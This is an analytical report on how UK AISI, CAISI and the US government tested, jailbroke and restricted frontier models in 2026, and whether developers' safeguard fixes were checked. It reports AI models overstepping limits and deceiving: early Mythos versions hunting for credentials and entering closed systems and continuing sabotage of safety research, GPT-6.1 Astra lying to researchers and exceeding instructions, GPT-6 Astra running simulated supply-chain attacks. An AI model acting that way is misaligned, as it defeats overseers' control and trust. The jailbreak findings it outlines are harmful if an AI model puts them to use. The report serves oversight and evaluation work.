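Developers can announce a fix before anyone else has confirmed that it works. UK AISI found ways past the cybersecurity safeguards of three major models before their general releases in April, June and July 2026. OpenAI reported repairs to two of them, and Anthropic released the third while UK AISI was still testing it. Neither developer reported that UK AISI had confirmed a repair to any of the models before its launch.

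### From a finding to a verified fix

If everything goes well, a repair takes four steps:

1. Finding. Testers show that an attack works and tell the developer enough to reproduce it.
2. Fix. The developer changes the safeguards.
3. Retest. The testers attack the changed system.
4. Release. Customers get the version that the testers attacked in step 3.

If a developer skips the retest or runs it on the wrong version, a fix can fail without anyone noticing. The fix may stop the exact attack that testers reported but not a slight variation. It may also work in the company's own tests but be missing from the product because of a configuration error. This is a realistic worry because UK AISI found configuration flaws in OpenAI's safeguards in 2025. Late changes can also undo a fix, for example if a developer loosens a filter because it blocks too many harmless requests.

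A fix is verified when people outside the developer attack the version customers get and find that the original attack no longer works. Ideally, they also report how much effort the next successful attack took. UK AISI has successfully attacked every system it has tested, so the time it needed is more informative than whether it succeeded. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. This 42-fold increase is close to the 40-fold difference in expert effort that UK AISI found between two models released six months apart. Similar measurements before and after a fix would show how much harder the fix had made attacks.

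### GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. The company rated it High in cybersecurity, one level below the top of its scale, and expanded its safeguards for the launch. The safeguards were of the same kinds as those for biology: trained refusals, a two-stage monitor and account bans. OpenAI also lets only vetted users do some advanced work, such as searching for software flaws on a large scale.

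According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), UK AISI found a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop. It also worked in longer sessions where the model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps. This is more dangerous than a single bad answer because a serious cyberattack takes many steps.

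OpenAI then made "several updates" to the safeguards. The version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't verify the final set-up, and OpenAI released the model without that check.

OpenAI doesn't describe or date the updates or the configuration problem. It also doesn't say that the jailbreak had stopped working. The updates were probably a response to the finding, but the card shows only that they came later. OpenAI may well have rerun the attack itself, though it reports no result.

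UK AISI had developed the attack in six hours, so rerunning it as a basic check would probably have been quick. Looking for variations would have taken longer. OpenAI doesn't explain why it didn't correct the configuration and wait for UK AISI to test again before release.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which draws on UK AISI's published results, gives the same account, except that it places the configuration problem in "the deployed version", which would mean that customers had the faulty set-up. OpenAI's phrase, "the version provided", more naturally means the copy that UK AISI received.

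OpenAI does offer some evidence about the final set-up, from separate campaigns in which other outside experts attacked the cyber safeguards. It reports that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks "from these campaigns". Unlike UK AISI's findings, this result applies to the released version. But it covers only attacks that these experts had already found and that OpenAI counted as verified and high-severity, so it doesn't show how the safeguards would handle a new attack. OpenAI describes UK AISI's test separately, so the claim doesn't cover UK AISI's jailbreak either. OpenAI doesn't state how many jailbreaks the campaigns produced, how long the experts worked, or who ran the final check.

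The claim is easy to read too broadly. Even Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), which criticised the release, repeated OpenAI's claim without the words "from these campaigns". The omission makes it sound as if OpenAI had blocked every severe jailbreak anyone had found, including UK AISI's.

CAISI also tested GPT-5.5, but OpenAI reports only its findings on the model's biological and cyber capabilities, so the card contains no second government assessment of the safeguards. UK AISI may have checked the fix after launch. By late October 2026 it had published a post on GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities, but none with a title about retesting the model's safeguards.

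### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The system cards for the next two models also report safeguard tests by UK AISI:

| Model and date of system card | What UK AISI found | What the developer reports fixing | Check of the fix by UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | A universal jailbreak | "Several updates" to the safeguards | Prevented by a configuration problem |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | A jailbreak for single questions that sometimes worked in longer tasks | Nothing by launch | None, as the first tests were still under way |
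| GPT-5.6, 9 July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in every round | The specific jailbreaks UK AISI reported | None reported for the last repairs |

Anthropic gave UK AISI the final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards, but UK AISI did not have enough time to test them fully. Fable 5 is the form of its model that Anthropic built for general use. Its filters flag cybersecurity requests, and in most of Anthropic's products an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead.

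Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) quotes UK AISI's interim findings. Within a few hours, testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. UK AISI was still developing the attack when Anthropic released the model.

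Anthropic reports no fix in response. It wrote that it planned to improve the system over time and would keep working with UK AISI. It revised the card twice in June but added no later results from UK AISI.

Anthropic had expected its filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. UK AISI's results don't settle whether they did, because the testers were only partway through at launch. UK AISI also warned that the times were not comparable with those from its tests of other models, because it had to adapt its methods in a "compressed testing window". So the figures for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 don't show which had the stronger safeguards.

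Two other tests of Anthropic's safeguards show that a retest using only known attacks can make safeguards look much stronger than they are. An unnamed partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on the launch version of Fable 5, and the model complied with none of the partner's harmful single questions. UK AISI got answers to questions of this kind within hours by developing its own attack.

In the second test, a company called Trajectory Labs attacked an earlier version of the safeguards and found a way to complete one of Anthropic's test tasks. It then needed five days to adapt the attack to the launch configuration, which it tested on Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. This is close to a proper retest, and it suggests that Anthropic's changes had made the attack harder without stopping it.

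A government agency examined one fix to Fable 5 after the model's release. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way past the safeguards, and Anthropic built a filter to block it while US restrictions kept the model off the market. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the restrictions. CAISI may have attacked the new filter or only examined Anthropic's evidence. The filter targeted the technique Amazon reported, so the review isn't evidence that Anthropic had dealt with UK AISI's jailbreak.

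The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the new filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. This gives Anthropic a reason to adjust the filter later, and any adjustment could make an earlier check out of date.

UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in rounds. It reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system in response, and UK AISI attacked it again, so each new round also tested how well the earlier fixes worked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours, and that the jailbreaks didn't appear to make the model less capable. As in 2025, the testers had inside access that real attackers lack.

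By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. This account is clearer than the one for GPT-5.5, and a company that can reproduce an attack can rerun it to test the fix. But OpenAI doesn't report that UK AISI checked the final fixes, and UK AISI expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks. OpenAI was more definite about four private red-teaming organisations that began work on 3 June, saying it had mitigated all their findings before launch.

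OpenAI published a before-and-after result for one attack, which its own automated system had found. Before OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the attacker could complete 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of exercises in reproducing known software flaws. Afterwards, the attacker could complete none. OpenAI also made the repair and measured the result itself, so the figures aren't independent, but they are still more informative than OpenAI's account of UK AISI's jailbreaks, which has no such figures.

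### The developer as judge of its own repair

OpenAI made the repair to GPT-5.5, its internal Safety Advisory Group judged the safeguards good enough, and the company decided to launch. Transformer complained that the public was at the mercy of a private company "grading its own homework". It accepted that GPT-5.5 might be perfectly safe, but objected that UK AISI couldn't confirm this and that OpenAI would have had no obligation to listen if UK AISI had disagreed.

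The blogger thezvi argued in *GPT 5.5* that if UK AISI could break in within six hours, a similarly skilled team could probably do it again in only modestly more time after OpenAI fixed what the first team found. The results for GPT-5.6 fit this prediction fairly well, although the comparison is rough because the testers had inside access.

If UK AISI can always find another jailbreak, a rule that it must find none before a release would block every release. A rule that it must confirm fixes for the jailbreaks it has reported would be much easier to meet, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without meeting even that standard.

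The main defence of these releases is that a jailbreak has to get past more than one barrier. OpenAI argues that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, so the effort required rises rapidly if an attacker needs a new jailbreak for each one. This is a good reason to worry less about jailbreaks that work on a single question, but it is much less reassuring about universal jailbreaks, which save the attacker from having to find a new one each time. OpenAI says this is why it concentrates on blocking universal jailbreaks.

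The other barriers include account monitoring and bans. Both critics accept that imperfect safeguards can help. Transformer called monitoring and bans "an extra level of security", and thezvi thought that making misuse annoying enough should work most of the time. As with GPT-5, the cards give no figures on how quickly OpenAI notices an attacker. In a deliberately difficult test, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught about 81% of the high-risk cyber examples.

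Developers can also keep repairing a model after launch. OpenAI runs automated attacks on GPT-5.6 continuously and has a rapid response team, and Anthropic promised to update its defences quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. Both companies control the safeguards around their models, so they can change those safeguards without waiting for customers to install anything. More time lets testers find flaws that they would miss in a rushed week before release. But attackers can use the model while a flaw remains open, and outsiders can't tell when a developer has closed it unless someone publishes the later results. Neither company promised to publish them when it described UK AISI's continuing work.

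## Models that developers held back by their own decision

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each chose not to make a model generally available. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and in September, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Both companies said they acted because of test results, but it is much less clear whether any of those results came from a government.

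### Causing, supporting and justifying

A government finding causes a decision to hold back a model if the developer would otherwise have released the model, or released it sooner or to more people. The finding supports the decision if the developer knew about it at the time but had enough evidence of its own to decide the same way. The finding justifies the decision if someone uses it to defend a decision the developer had already made.

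Suppose a company's engineers discover on Monday that a new model can hack into banks, and the company cancels the launch on Wednesday. If a government institute reports the same problem on Tuesday, its report probably only supports the decision, and a report on Friday could only justify the decision afterward. The Tuesday report would be a cause of the cancellation if the engineers had missed the problem, or if managers had planned to launch anyway and the institute changed their minds.

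Dates alone are not enough to tell whether a finding caused the decision to hold a model back or only supported it. That depends on what the managers would have done without the finding, which often only they could say.

A supporting finding can still help people inside a company who want to hold a model back argue against colleagues who want to sell it, and it may affect details such as which customers get access. A finding that arrives after the decision can be useful to the public, who would otherwise have only the company's word that the model was dangerous.

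### Anthropic's reasons for restricting Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity.

In the system card, Anthropic attributes this decision to what it saw "in our testing". The model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Defenders and attackers can both use this ability, and Anthropic thought a general release could speed up attacks.

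Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the hacking challenges the company ran from Cybench, a public set, in each of ten attempts. The model reproduced 83% of the known flaws in CyberGym, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. In another test, models had to turn crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos Preview did this reliably, while Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts in earlier work on the same flaws.

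Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction. The company states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the policy, and the assessment under the policy had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, found it alarming that the policy had not caught a danger serious enough to keep the model off the market. He attributed this partly to the policy not treating cyberattacks as a major category of risk, and concluded that the public has to trust Anthropic to do the sensible thing whether or not its rules require it.

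The lack of a rule also makes the cause of the decision harder to trace. If the policy had required Anthropic to restrict any model that passed a certain test, outsiders could ask whose test it was. Instead, the company made a judgement, and its account of the decision omits the date and the names of the people who made it.

Much can happen before outside testers matter, as an earlier decision by Anthropic shows. The company held a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use an early version widely from 24 February. It describes the review as internal and mentions no government role. thezvi called this decision point potentially the most important, because a badly misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company that built it. Anthropic later acknowledged that when it first deployed the early versions internally, it had not known how much risk they posed. Some of them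 had searched for login credentials and got into systems the company had deliberately closed to them.

### What government testers had seen of Mythos Preview

Anthropic says it gave the model to outside groups for testing, "including government organizations", and used their results in its overall risk assessment. The tests covered cybersecurity, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Anthropic doesn't name the government organisations. According to The New York Times, UK AISI was the only one outside the US with access for safety testing. Anthropic's use of the plural "organizations" therefore suggests that at least one American agency also took part. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but neither Anthropic nor the Times identifies it as a tester.

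The testers probably had results before the announcement. Anthropic says it shared pre-release versions with outside partners, though it doesn't give dates. UK AISI published its findings six days after the announcement. It says even its lightest tests take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, so it had presumably started before 7 April.

Government findings could therefore have reached Anthropic in time to influence the decision. But the company's explanation of the decision cites only its own testing. It reports outside cyber tests in a separate section, again without naming the testers. They worked with an early version of the model and found that it:

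- was the first to complete one of their private cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with realistic weaknesses
- completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than 10 hours
- could carry out an entire attack by itself on at least a small company's network with weak security
- could not complete a range that simulated industrial equipment
- found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, a computer environment meant to keep a program contained.

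UK AISI may have produced some of these results. It uses a simulated corporate attack of this kind, although The New York Times reports that a skilled person would need 20 hours to complete it. The section also uses the British spelling "defences", while Anthropic writes "defense" elsewhere in the card. This is weak evidence at best, and even if UK AISI supplied the whole section, Anthropic doesn't present it as a reason for the restriction.

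The outside results would also have made a weaker case for restricting the model. They showed that it could combine known kinds of weakness to break into poorly defended networks. Anthropic was worried about new flaws in widely used software, but the model found no novel exploits in the one outside test for them that the card reports. The outside results are a lower bound, since the model did better the longer it could work, up to the limit in the tests. Still, what Anthropic itself found was more alarming and would probably have been enough on its own.

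Unnamed outside testers also found something worrying that was unrelated to cybersecurity. They gave Mythos Preview a record of work in which an AI had already started to undermine safety research, and asked it to continue. An early version carried on the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic said it was disappointed, but considered the weakness fairly narrow. It attributes the limited release "largely" to cyber capabilities, which leaves room for other reasons, but it doesn't name this result as one.

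Anthropic's statement that it incorporated outside results into its risk assessment is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If that assessment is the one under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the government results went into a process that concluded the risk was low, and the decision to restrict the model was made outside that process.

It seems unlikely that the US government formally asked Anthropic for a restriction. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), a request about GPT-5.6 in June was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch beforehand. Officials could still have advised Anthropic informally, or British officials could have spoken to the company privately.

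On this evidence, whatever the government testers told Anthropic privately most likely supported a decision the company would have made anyway. No public evidence shows that the testers caused the decision.

UK AISI published its findings too late to affect the decision to restrict the model, but they supported it well. Until then, the public had relied mostly on Anthropic's own account. thezvi was willing to believe the company because it had demonstrated real bugs and major security firms had joined the programme, so a false claim would quickly have backfired. UK AISI, by contrast, was not selling the model, and security experts widely cited its results.

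The private findings may have mattered more for later models. Anthropic wrote that the findings in the card, which include the outside tests, would inform future releases and their safeguards. In Mythos Preview, it monitored the most dangerous cyber requests without blocking them, so that trusted defenders could work freely, but it planned to block them in generally available models. Fable 5 came out in June with filters of this kind. Anthropic may have relied on government results in designing them, but it hasn't linked any particular filter to those results.

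### GPT-6.1 Astra

There is much less evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the model's planned October launch. OpenAI confirmed the same day that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without asking for further directions.

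Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that these findings came from internal testing and that the model also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had expected the model to be especially good at handling tasks without human help, which makes such behaviour more dangerous because nobody may be watching.

This kind of problem is harder for a developer to fix than a jailbreak, because a filter that blocks requests for malware does little to stop a model from exceeding its instructions on a harmless task. OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings. It published the successor's system card, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November, only seven weeks after the cancellation.

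It is not publicly known whether any government institute tested GPT-6.1 Astra, and no one has said publicly that a government finding played a part in OpenAI's decision not to release it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and mentions no government test of the model. This is only mild evidence that there was none, because Jackson argues that a private company shouldn't make such decisions, and that argument is strongest if OpenAI acted alone.

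A government may have tested a cancelled model even if no test was published, because developers usually disclose government testing in the system card that accompanies a release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers those two models and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The institute may never have had access to that model, or it may have tested it and kept the results confidential because the model was unreleased.

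A British test was less likely than usual that month because the White House interrupted UK AISI's access to new models for 17 days. An American test is somewhat more plausible, since American agencies were to go first, but there is no public sign of one.

On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, UK AISI published a report on supply-chain attacks in simulations by a different model, GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes how that model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated software projects. This closely resembles the behaviour Jain described, so someone who saw both headlines could reasonably, but mistakenly, think that British testers had stopped the launch.

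UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra might have had an indirect effect, if their findings led OpenAI to examine the next version more strictly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has sections on these tests, which covered the model's alignment and how well people can monitor its reasoning. Nobody has said that the findings led to stricter examination, and the tests did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6 Astra itself.

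OpenAI had its own reasons to be strict. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, after internal evaluations, the company could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet tighter security requirements. OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

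OpenAI says it then introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. This evaluation is separate from the decision to launch a product, but it shows that the company already had tests that could stop a model. A purely internal decision on GPT-6.1 Astra would be consistent with that.

The decision also hurt OpenAI commercially. Jackson points out that the company had to scrap the model just before DevDay, its developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also notes signs that investors were reacting badly to safety concerns, which makes it less likely that the decision was a publicity stunt to make the technology look powerful. The commercial damage makes it more believable that OpenAI was really worried about the model, but outsiders still can't tell from it whether the worry began with the company's own tests or with a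 government's.

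## Releases restricted by the US government in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted two releases. It ordered Anthropic to block foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led the company to switch both models off. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to only a small group of approved customers. These are the clearest cases of a government restricting a release. It is harder to tell what they show about government testing, because a private company's finding prompted the order to Anthropic, and officials made the request to OpenAI before they had finished testing the model.

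### The executive order on early access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a week before Anthropic launched Fable 5. Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) attributes the order largely to concern about Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking abilities.

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

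By the same deadline, agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could use it to find out whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. If a developer used the whole process, the public release would come after the partners' early access, so the public might wait much longer than 30 days.

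The lobbying firm BGR (2026) compared the signed order with a May draft that Trump had rejected. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The lead agencies in the signed order are the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the order doesn't mention CAISI by name. Unlike the draft, it requires the lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary.

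Trump included a clause stating that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The clause doesn't ban licensing under other laws, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under those laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

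Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected Project Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive that took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

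The directive didn't restrict American citizens, but its practical effect was much broader than its terms. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) describes developers whose automated work stopped partway through and companies that rushed to switch to rival models.

Reuters obtained the letter, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters report in Dawn, 2026). Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. He required a licence to export the models or transfer them to a foreign national within the US, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic didn't comply.

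An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Other experts doubted that it applied. Customers generally use an AI model remotely, on the developer's computers, and export regulations don't control remote access.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned the directive in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June. The letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), describes the directive as an "is informed" notice, which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. The members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires before it identifies a new technology to control. They also asked which technical evaluations and red-team reports supported the decision and who had prepared them.

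### What prompted the directive

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's national security concern. In the copy Reuters saw, Lutnick mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. These accounts can both be true, since Lutnick could have named a general danger without describing evidence for it.

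The directive's immediate trigger seems to have been a report from Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards with prompts that made it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On the day of the directive, Anthropic said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix any flaws.

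The administration blamed Anthropic's response as well as the jailbreak. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), officials said that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had not taken them seriously, which suggests some earlier contact about the problem. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the administration had contacted the company on the Friday of the directive. The members of Congress asked when officials first raised their concerns and whether they had asked Anthropic to pause or fix the model voluntarily before ordering it to act.

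A government test wasn't the trigger in any of these accounts, although government testers had examined Fable 5. Anthropic says that it, the US government, UK AISI and others spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards in the weeks before launch. The person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, which may mean only that officials raised no objection. The government's testing didn't stop the release, but a report from a private company led to a shutdown three days after launch.

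Anthropic argued that Amazon's finding was minor. In its own tests, less capable models, including its older Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get from other models.

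Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models it used, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. On 14 June, more than 80 outside cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got from the model. Officials could reasonably worry that a more determined attacker would extend the technique to tasks that weaker models can't do, because UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 had worked on some longer malicious tasks before the launch.

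Amazon's report explains the restrictions on Mythos 5 less well than those on Fable 5. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards and was available only to chosen partners, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave little new reason to restrict it. Concern about who those partners were is a better explanation. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials were concerned about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company.

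Politics may also have influenced the decision. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. There is no public evidence that officials issued the directive to punish Anthropic, and they restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later. But the earlier dispute could help explain why Anthropic received an order with the threat of prosecution when OpenAI received only a request.

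The most likely explanation is that Amazon's finding prompted officials to act and their existing fears about the models' abilities made them act forcefully. A test result therefore helped take a model off the market, but the result came from Amazon. The decision to respond with export controls instead of asking for a fix was political.

### How the two models returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the directive. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined a meeting at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Lutnick held regular calls with the company, and he and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped defuse the conflict, according to Axios.

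On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, to let Mythos 5 return in part. He cited "significant progress" in addressing the risks and Anthropic's promise to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. His department had assessed "diversion risks", the chance that the technology would reach someone it wasn't intended for, and he concluded that appropriate safeguards were in place.

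Under Lutnick's terms, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to the letter, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Semafor reported that more than 100 institutions were approved, including major companies and government agencies. The export controls still applied to everyone else. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and to tighten the licence requirements again if circumstances changed.

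The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. By 27 June several agencies had decided it could safely return, but Axios reported that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

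The best-documented change to Fable 5 is the new filter against Amazon's technique. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government to train the filter and that the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

Anthropic probably made this repair more because of the directive than because of the danger it saw in the jailbreak. The company deliberately sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, because a jailbreak that only gets them through still doesn't get dangerous requests through. Anthropic said that Amazon's technique fell within this margin and had involved only routine defensive work. Without the directive, it might have fixed the problem later or decided that the fix wasn't worth the extra false alarms.

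Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". This is stronger evidence of testing than the press reports, which mention only a CAISI review, but Anthropic is the only source for the verdict. If CAISI did think so highly of the old safeguards, its results gave little support for keeping Fable 5 off the market. They may have helped to bring it back, in which case government testing did affect the release.

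Nobody has published the standard that Fable 5 had to meet. The members of Congress had asked for the specific criteria and the name of the decision-maker. Several agencies had to agree, two cabinet secretaries were involved in the talks, and Anthropic was making wider promises at the same time. The remaining agencies may have agreed because of CAISI's results, or the results may only have made a political settlement easier to justify.

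The only clear change for Mythos 5 was in who could use it. Lutnick didn't describe the safeguards that had satisfied him, and Axios said it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. The government kept influence over access after its formal controls ended on 30 June, because Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on when its other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, could have the model.

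Anthropic also made several commitments when it announced Fable 5's return:

- It would give government partners expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers.
- It would quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share its new safeguards for independent testing.
- It would provide computing power for government testing and research.

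Anthropic said some of this continued existing work. But Lutnick had cited Anthropic's promise to cooperate when he eased the restrictions, so the commitments were probably one of the conditions for the models' return. They could matter more than the filter because they apply to future models.

The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common way to rate jailbreaks. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low for added ability. It might score higher for ease of use, since it seems to have needed little more than a request to fix some code. A shared scale would have made clearer what the two sides disagreed about in June, though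 it wouldn't have removed the disagreement.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met White House officials in early June. On 24 June Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The next day Axios reported that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to limit the release.

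A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were good enough. The source denied that the administration was becoming more heavy-handed in general.

OpenAI complied on 26 June and opened a preview to about 20 companies. The government had approved each of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. OpenAI had known it might need to stagger the release but hadn't expected limits this severe.

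Descriptions of the approval process differ. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report by The Information quoted in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports a third description, from OpenAI, that the company shared names and the government gave feedback. If OpenAI turned away every customer the government objected to, these descriptions differ little in practice.

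Legally, this was very different from the directive to Anthropic. OpenAI needed no licence, faced no stated penalty and described its cooperation as voluntary. But two weeks earlier the government had effectively shut down a competitor's best models, so OpenAI had reason to fear an order if it refused. There is no public evidence that an official threatened one. OpenAI said it was accepting a short-term step because it saw this as the best path to a broad release within weeks.

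It is unclear whether a government test prompted the request. Officials may have judged the model's capabilities "Mythos-like" from OpenAI's own results, from tests by CAISI or from both. OpenAI's published results partly support that judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known software flaws into attacks, and used only about a third as much output. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself.

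OpenAI also gave one of its own reasons for a "phased release", which was that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model. It might have released the model in stages even without the request. The government probably influenced mainly how small the first stage was and who was included in it.

### What changed during the preview

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 further during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source confirmed that the administration had approved the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI announced the launch date that night and released the model on Thursday 9 July. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) called GPT-5.6 the first American frontier model cleared through a government access process.

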